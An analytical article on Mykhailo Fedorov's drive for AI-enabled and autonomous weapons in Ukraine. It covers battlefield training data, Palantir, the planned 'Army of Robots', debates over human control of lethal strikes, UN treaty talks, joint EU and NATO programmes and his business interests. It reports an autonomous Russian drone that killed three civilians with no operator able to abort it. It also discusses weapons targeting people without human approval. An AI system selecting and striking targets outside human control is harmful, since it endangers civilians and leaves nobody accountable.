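Fedorov argued for AI much as he argued for drones, saying that Ukraine had to "defeat Russia in every technological cycle". In the autumn of 2025 he wanted every frontline drone to have machine vision and AI. By then Brave1 had registered more than 300 AI-based products, and the military used more than 70 of them, though a product counts as used whether it equips one unit or the whole army.

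As defence minister, Fedorov set up the Defence AI Centre A1 in March 2026. Its staff analyse combat data, try to forecast what Russian forces will do, and develop autonomous systems and command tools. The centre's head, Danylo Tsvok, said that tightly integrated machines and software could protect the front line within three to five years, which is a long time in a war where, according to Fedorov, weapons can go out of date in months.

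The data may be more valuable than the centre. Developers train recognition software on examples, and no other country has as many from a current war between large armies. The ministry opened labelled battlefield footage to companies from allied countries in the spring of 2026 through a programme called Avengers Labs, on condition that Ukraine receives the models they train. About 20 had expressed interest by May. Kramer puts the library at more than 5 million videos, while The Insider reports around 5 million frames, which would make only 56 hours of film if they were consecutive and ran at 25 per second. Frames seem more likely, because labelling millions of whole videos would take so much work.

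Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform that Ukraine created with the American data-analysis company Palantir, focuses on aerial targets. Fedorov said in May that more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models. Better recognition of these targets should ease the shortage of interceptor pilots.

Palantir's work in Ukraine began when its chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022. Its software combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, so commanders do not have to collect them from systems that cannot exchange data. According to Fedorov, by May 2026 Ukraine was using Palantir's systems to analyse air attacks and plan long-range strikes into Russia. Software used this way influences which targets people consider, long before any drone takes off. Ukrainian engineers and soldiers developed much of the country's own targeting software, but Palantir is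 another foreign company on which the war effort partly depends.

### The Army of Robots

On 26 September 2026, two months after leaving office, Fedorov announced the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. He wants a humanoid robot to kill a Russian soldier within six months, and Ukrainian forces to take a Russian position within a year without using infantry. Farrell reports that Fedorov called the project an "ecosystem" of investment, development and testing, and that his press team did not reply when asked which organisation was behind it.

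Four days later he described the machine more modestly, preferring to call it "humanoid-like", and expected a first prototype in about a month, according to Чиренко. It would reload machine guns, replace the batteries in sensors and launch drones. Such robots cost $40,000 to $70,000 each, and he wanted to cut the price to between $10,000 and $20,000 because the army might need tens of thousands.

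The six-month goal does not match these first jobs. A robot that reliably changes batteries under fire would save lives without killing anyone, and a single kill by a humanoid could be little more than a demonstration. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) describes the larger ambition for robots to take over mine clearance, reconnaissance, supply and casualty evacuation. Wheeled and tracked vehicles already do some of this work, and it is not obvious that legs would help.

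Whether the one-year goal is achievable depends on what counts as taking a position. Farrell notes that some Ukrainian units have already attacked with ground robots alone, but that commanders did not consider the ground taken until soldiers stood on it. People also have to recharge and reload the robots. In the AI-generated video that Fedorov posted with the announcement, soldiers enter a position after robots have cleared it. That kind of assault looks achievable within a year, but holding the position without people would be much harder.

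### Fedorov on human control

Fedorov has wanted autonomous drones since at least July 2025, but his main argument for them has changed. At that time, his concern was the safety of drone operators. He told RBC-Ukraine that he wanted to move pilots as far away as possible and "eventually implement autonomy", which Komersant Ukrainian's *Fedorov* (2025) translates as a move to "full autonomy".

By May 2026 he was presenting autonomy as a form of national defence. "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," he told Kramer, and countries that had them would be protected. In July he said remote piloting would lead to autonomous systems that attack targets, and then to autonomous drones that fight each other. The voiceover in his September video was more cautious, saying that people control the robots from a safe distance. He did not promise in any of these statements that a person would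 always approve a lethal strike, and he treated human control as a temporary stage in the technology's development.

The nuclear comparison is hard to reconcile with his own theory of the war. Nuclear weapons deter because a few can destroy a city and an attacker cannot count on stopping them all. Autonomous drones are cheap, and if Russia copies what Ukraine invents, any protection they give lasts only until Russia has them too. Both countries are already testing them, and neither has stopped attacking the other. They could still protect a country by inflicting losses too heavy for an invader to continue, but only if they work better than the invader's own machines.

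### The objections

António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has always regarded it as "morally repugnant" to give machines full power to take human life, his disarmament chief told UN Geneva (2025). In August 2026 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting humans autonomously. On 16 November he asked governments meeting in Geneva to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

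Pope Leo XIV puts more weight on responsibility and reliability. In *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, Silverman (2026) quotes his demand that decisions on life and the use of force stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". The pope also said a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee.

In early 2025 every branch of the Ukrainian military told an interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that it did not yet trust the technology, because the software raised too many false alarms. Even a low error rate can endanger civilians. Suppose 1,000 civilian and 20 military vehicles use a road behind the front, and the software recognises 18 of the military ones but wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilian ones. It marks 28 vehicles, and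 ten of them are civilian. An operator who checks each one can reject those ten, but cannot do so if the drone has lost its link. The risk is lower in the strip along the front where few civilians remain, and lower still when the target is another drone.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia to hit propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise. It missed, struck a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. The software did not target those people, and a piloted drone could also have hit the wall, but nobody could have called off this attack.

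It is also unclear who would be held responsible for the deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the Russian operators had selected a category of target, not a specific victim, while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, only decisions made before launch can count, and investigators may never learn what its camera saw. Some lawyers respond that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for the result. That seems right for a commander who sends an unreliable drone into a busy town, but it is harder to apply when no one could have foreseen the failure.

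McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Jamming makes that plausible, because a side that requires human confirmation loses every drone whose link fails. Schmidt, whose company sells such drones, sees the same danger and compares it to the chemical weapons race of the First World War. He thinks states could adopt autonomous weapons en masse even if they would prefer stricter limits.

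### The reply from Fedorov's side

Fedorov told Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think", and his aides said the technology mostly identified military equipment, not soldiers. That may describe current use, but the training data also includes individual infantrymen and footage of people running or hiding as drones approach, so developers can use it to build software that finds people.

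His better argument is that machines save Ukrainian soldiers. He said in July that robots and drones should fight wherever possible, and he expects that eventually only machines will fight in the strip along the front. If that happened, much of the moral objection would no longer apply. But as minister he also aimed to raise Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000, so for now the weapons he promotes are for use against people.

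Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, partly supports Fedorov's side. He told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He also called human confirmation a "nonsensical argument", because an operator under pressure nearly always defers to the machine. If he is right, requiring confirmation protects fewer people than it appears to. Removing it could still do harm, because even a hurried operator will sometimes notice a civilian vehicle such as a school bus.

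Ukraine can also argue that restraint would bind only one side. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, says Ukraine was among the states at the Geneva conference that supported or would accept a new protocol, while Russia led the resistance. The United States was also reluctant to accept binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference, which works by consensus, agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists there said drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. Both of Fedorov's deadlines for the Army of Robots fall before the talks are due to end.

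## Fedorov's warnings to Western allies

In an interview with the news agency AFP in Paris, reported on 3 December 2026, Fedorov said that Europe had fallen seriously behind in military technology. PRO TV Chișinău's *Fostul ministru ucrainean Mîhailo Fedorov avertizează* (2026) reports his argument that drones, AI and robots are changing how armies fight, and that Russia, China and North Korea are investing heavily in them while the big Western technology companies do nothing. He warned that these three countries, which he called an "axis of evil", could gain the resources to dictate the rules worldwide, and that the West would lose its advantage.

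Fedorov wants Europe to strengthen its armies, invest in defence and, above all, change "the rules of the game" for its companies. His record in Ukraine suggests he means measures like Brave1's grants and frontline trials, and the profit margins of up to 25 per cent he favours on large state contracts so that firms can pay for their own research.

Fedorov had been more hopeful in July 2025. He told RBC-Ukraine that over the previous year Ukraine's Western partners had "begun learning rapidly". They were investing in Ukrainian companies and helping them set up abroad.

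On 24 June 2026, Fedorov spoke as defence minister at RUSI's Land Warfare Conference in London, mostly about Ukraine's needs. *Fedorov Urges Allies to Scale Up Air Defense, Drone and Artillery Support* (Savić, 2026) lists his priorities as air defence, drone and missile production, and long-range artillery. He also said that Ukraine would be at a disadvantage in a conventional war of attrition and needed "asymmetric steps" and a lead in innovation, according to *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* (Petrov). Five months after asking allies in London to help Ukraine keep its lead, he told them in Paris to worry about their own. The slow progress of the joint programmes he helped to start may partly explain the change.

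### What came of the joint programmes

Fedorov and Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defence and space, announced BraveTech EU in Rome on 11 July 2025. The European Commission's launch page, *BraveTech EU*, proposed up to €50 million each from the EU and Ukraine, together about twice what Brave1 had given out by then. Fedorov said that European firms already had useful products, such as autonomous drones and jam-resistant antennas, but no way to bring them to Ukraine and learn what needed fixing. In his version of the plan, Brave1 would give grants to the best European and Ukrainian start-ups and test their products at the front.

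The first step was a hackathon in October 2025, where 471 participants developed 129 proposals, according to the European Commission's *Bringing bold ideas to the frontline* (2025). That autumn, Fedorov complained that EU bureaucracy was delaying the main programme's launch, as dev.ua's *Ukraine is preparing BraveTech EU to invest in European miltech startups* reports. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) agreed to give the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military equipment together, €35 million to run field trials.

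The first six winners followed in July 2026, one each from France, Poland, Germany, Finland, Estonia and Latvia. The European Defence Agency's *EDA will work with the first group of innovators under BraveTech EU* (2026) describes their products, which include software for drone swarms, a ground robot, a radio network that should survive disruption, and rocket-propelled ammunition for fights between drones. The agency's programme page, *BraveTech EU*, lists the prizes for each round.

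| Stage of one BraveTech EU round | Teams paid | Prize per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day development events | 6 | €120,000 | €720,000 |
| Selection for the second field trial | 4 | €300,000 | €1.2 million |
| Final winners | 2 | €500,000 | €1 million |

One round therefore pays out €2.92 million in prizes, which is useful to a start-up with a prototype but far too little to equip an army. The first field trial is in Portugal, at the opposite end of the EU's mainland from the front, and uses scenarios the agency developed with Portuguese army experts. The second follows in 2027. The final winners will be chosen at least a year and a half after the announcement in Rome, where Fedorov said nobody knew what the battlefield would look like in six months. His original idea has also changed. None of the first six winners is Ukrainian, and the trials take place in what the agency calls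 a "battlefield-like environment".

The joint competition with NATO has moved even more slowly. In November 2025 Fedorov announced UNITE – Brave NATO, with a first budget of €10 million (Haladei, 2025, *NATO and Ukraine launch joint defence innovation programme worth €10m*). Each team has to include a Ukrainian company and one from a NATO country, and the first contest is for defences against drones and other air attacks. The NCIA, the NATO agency running the alliance's side, expected joint bids in February 2026 and said that funding could grow to €50 million. NATO (2025) promised winners in the spring, but in late March it was still inviting companies to register and look for partners (NATO, 2026).

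Applications opened only in late July, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). Each side can give a team €250,000 or €500,000, so the budget covers ten to twenty teams. Neither NATO nor Brave1 appears to have named winners by early December. Unlike BraveTech EU, the contest requires every product to go through Test in Ukraine, Brave1's scheme for testing foreign weapons.

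Western bureaucracy was probably not the only cause of the delay. Ukraine's cabinet adopted common rules for joint grants with NATO, Norway, France, Germany and Lithuania only in June 2026, and the prime minister, Yuliia Svyrydenko, said they gave a "green light" for launching the contests quickly (Алексєєв, 2026, *Україна відкриває міжнародні грантові конкурси для defense tech*). If the contests needed that green light, Ukraine was also delaying them. In the autumn of 2025, Fedorov had himself urged Ukraine to modernise its export rules quickly, or Ukrainian companies would end up making drones "with the logo of another country".

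Kubilius suggested that Fedorov's dismissal could affect joint projects, according to ZN.UA's *У ЄС хвилюються за drone deal*. Cooperation continued without him. Чиренко reported that in the autumn two Ukrainian companies became the first to win NATO tenders, and Ukraine signed an agreement with DIANA, the alliance's accelerator for defence start-ups, that opens more than 200 test sites to Ukrainian firms. NATO members also have a reason to build weapons with Ukraine, because they can count investment in its arms industry towards their target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence.

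Joint production involves larger numbers than the contests do. As minister, Fedorov discussed it with a French delegation and wrote on Telegram that it was "critically important" for the defence of Ukraine and all of Europe, according to Interfax-Ukraine. In April 2026 Germany and Ukraine agreed on 5,000 AI-assisted drones. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the 8 million drones Zelenskyy said Ukraine could make in a year. However, most of those would be small FPVs, and the German agreement may cover larger, more capable aircraft.

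### Is Europe really behind?

The best evidence on Europe, a confidential EU report leaked in October 2026, supports Fedorov on results but not on money. Euronews' *Only a third of EU counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030* (2026) reports that investment in defences against drones grew sixfold in 2025, but only about a third of the programmes will deliver by 2030 because governments buy separately and industry struggles to keep up with the technology. A programme that starts in 2026 and delivers in 2030 takes four years, while Ukraine's one-click interceptor went from prototype to combat in less than a year.

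This makes his demand for new rules more convincing than his demand for more investment. Germany's armaments chief, Carsten Stawitzki, holds a similar view. According to Kyiv Post's *Germany Cites Ukraine’s Wartime Model* (2026), he said that multinational programmes can take too long, and Germany cited Ukraine's wartime model in urging the EU to fund two or three competing projects instead of one. Competition costs more at first because governments pay for some designs they will never buy. But it makes sense when nobody can predict which design will work, and a single shared programme can leave every participating army waiting for the same late product.

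Kubilius says Europe makes a sixth as many drones as Ukraine. That gap is large given that Europe has many times Ukraine's population and wealth, but it is a poor measure of readiness. Ukraine uses its drones almost as fast as it gets them, whereas a European army at peace would have to store most of what it bought. If Fedorov is right that weapons can go out of date in months, drones bought in 2026 might be of little use in 2028. Europe would do better to keep factories that can expand quickly, buy enough drones for training, and update the designs as the war changes, and its current output shows little about whether it can do that.

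### Russia, China and North Korea

Fedorov gave AFP no spending figures for the three countries, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is strong for Russia, which has expanded its drone force, produces hundreds of long-range drones a day and switched quickly to jet-powered models.

China's advantage is mainly in manufacturing, which Ukraine itself relies on. When RBC-Ukraine asked in 2025 about dependence on Chinese components, Fedorov said that one Ukrainian drone had only Ukrainian parts and that many others were 50 to 80 per cent local. If Europe makes far more drones with Chinese motors, cameras and batteries, it too will depend on a country that Fedorov counts among the West's adversaries.

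The case for North Korea is the weakest. The country has gained experience of drone warfare by sending soldiers to fight for Russia, but its economy is tiny next to Europe's. Even if it spends a large share of its income on weapons, it adds little to what the other two can spend.

Fedorov's complaint about Western technology companies is too sweeping. He may have had in mind the largest consumer technology companies, which have far more engineers and money than any drone maker. But American companies and investors, including one who now backs Fedorov, supply several of the best-known Western technologies in this war. Palantir has worked in Ukraine since 2022, Starlink carries much of the army's communications, and a former head of Google makes the Hornet drone.

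### How far Ukraine's experience applies to NATO

Some Western analysts doubt that NATO forces can apply all the lessons of a static front, and they argue that training, doctrine and supply matter as much as new equipment. Fedorov made part of the same argument in a 2025 interview. The interviewer said American soldiers in Germany were just learning to drop grenades from drones, and asked whether Ukraine was now far ahead of many NATO countries. Fedorov answered that their doctrines differed. He said the United States aims to control the air with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, destroy the enemy's radars and then launch missiles. Ukraine leads in drones for a front where nobody controls the air, he said, but would need years or even decades of research to catch up in some other technologies.

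If NATO's air forces could fight as their doctrine describes, they would hit Russian drone crews, depots and factories, and the front might never settle into the kind of trench war that made FPVs so important. NATO would then waste money by copying Ukraine's whole arsenal. But Russia has many air defence missiles, as Fedorov pointed out in the same interview, so NATO could fail to gain control of the air or need weeks to do so. Meanwhile, its soldiers would face Russian drone units with years of practice.

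The lessons about air defence transfer better, because a Shahed can fly hundreds of kilometres to a power station wherever the front is and whether or not it moves. A European country that fired a Patriot at every cheap drone would soon run out of missiles, as Ukraine would have. The leaked EU report is more worrying than the general comparison of drone output because the delayed programmes are the ones Europe would need in almost any war with Russia.

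Fedorov's requests in London also show the limits of new equipment. He asked for modern 155 mm shells that reach at least 30 kilometres, because guns firing older ones have to come within range of drones to hit their targets. He also acknowledged that Ukraine was struggling to recruit soldiers, even though it had raised pay for infantry and assault troops to about $7,000 a month. A NATO army that bought thousands of drones but neglected shells, pilots and infantry would soon have similar problems.

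### Fedorov's interests

Fedorov now has a financial interest in Western governments and investors taking his advice. He told AFP he is setting up a private company, Mission Defense, to work on an "army of robots". Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was its first major investor, and Fedorov was also raising money in the United States, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*. Ukraine was already using Palantir's systems while Fedorov was a minister, and Karp's investment became public less than seven weeks after Fedorov left office. The timing does not show that either man did the other a favour, but both stand to gain if the West spends more on military AI.

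He has also planned a fund for Ukrainian defence start-ups and for new companies making battlefield robots, interceptor drones and cheap AI-guided missiles, according to Tech.eu's *Former Ukraine defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov plans new defence tech investment fund* (2026). Six days before that report, he told Reuters that Ukraine was "slowly losing" the war, partly because it was slow to adopt new technology, according to Meduza's *Ousted Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is ‘slowly losing’* (2026). He also has political reasons to criticise the government. In Paris he called on Ukraine to prepare for elections, though he did not say he would run.

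Fedorov's post in Italy creates a different conflict of interest. The Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, called him the day after his dismissal, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine dismissed its defense minister in July*, and Fedorov agreed in August to advise on innovation. He said he would help Italy develop modern military technology and improve its defence sector, according to hromadske's *Former Ukrainian defense minister Fedorov becomes adviser to Italy’s defense chief*. He has rare wartime experience, but if he recommends robots or interceptors, he will be recommending the kind of product his own businesses hope to sell. Crosetto would need advice from someone else before buying them.

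Much of the warning predates these interests. In Ukrinform's *In a few years, defense technology companies worth more than a billion* (2023), Fedorov wrote that technology gives an army an advantage even over a much larger opponent. By March 2024, he was saying that Ukraine could defeat Russia faster if the big technology companies came together (Davies, *If Big Tech 'comes together,' Ukraine could defeat Russia faster*, 2024). His complaint about EU bureaucracy dates from 2025, when he was a minister with no company to finance.

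Fedorov's claim that Europe is seriously behind is harder to trace to his time in office, since in July 2025 he praised how quickly the West was learning. It is also the claim most likely to help him raise money. The leaked EU report and Stawitzki's criticism give Europeans better reason than Fedorov's word to think their procurement is too slow. His prediction that Russia, China and North Korea will overtake the West has no comparable support.
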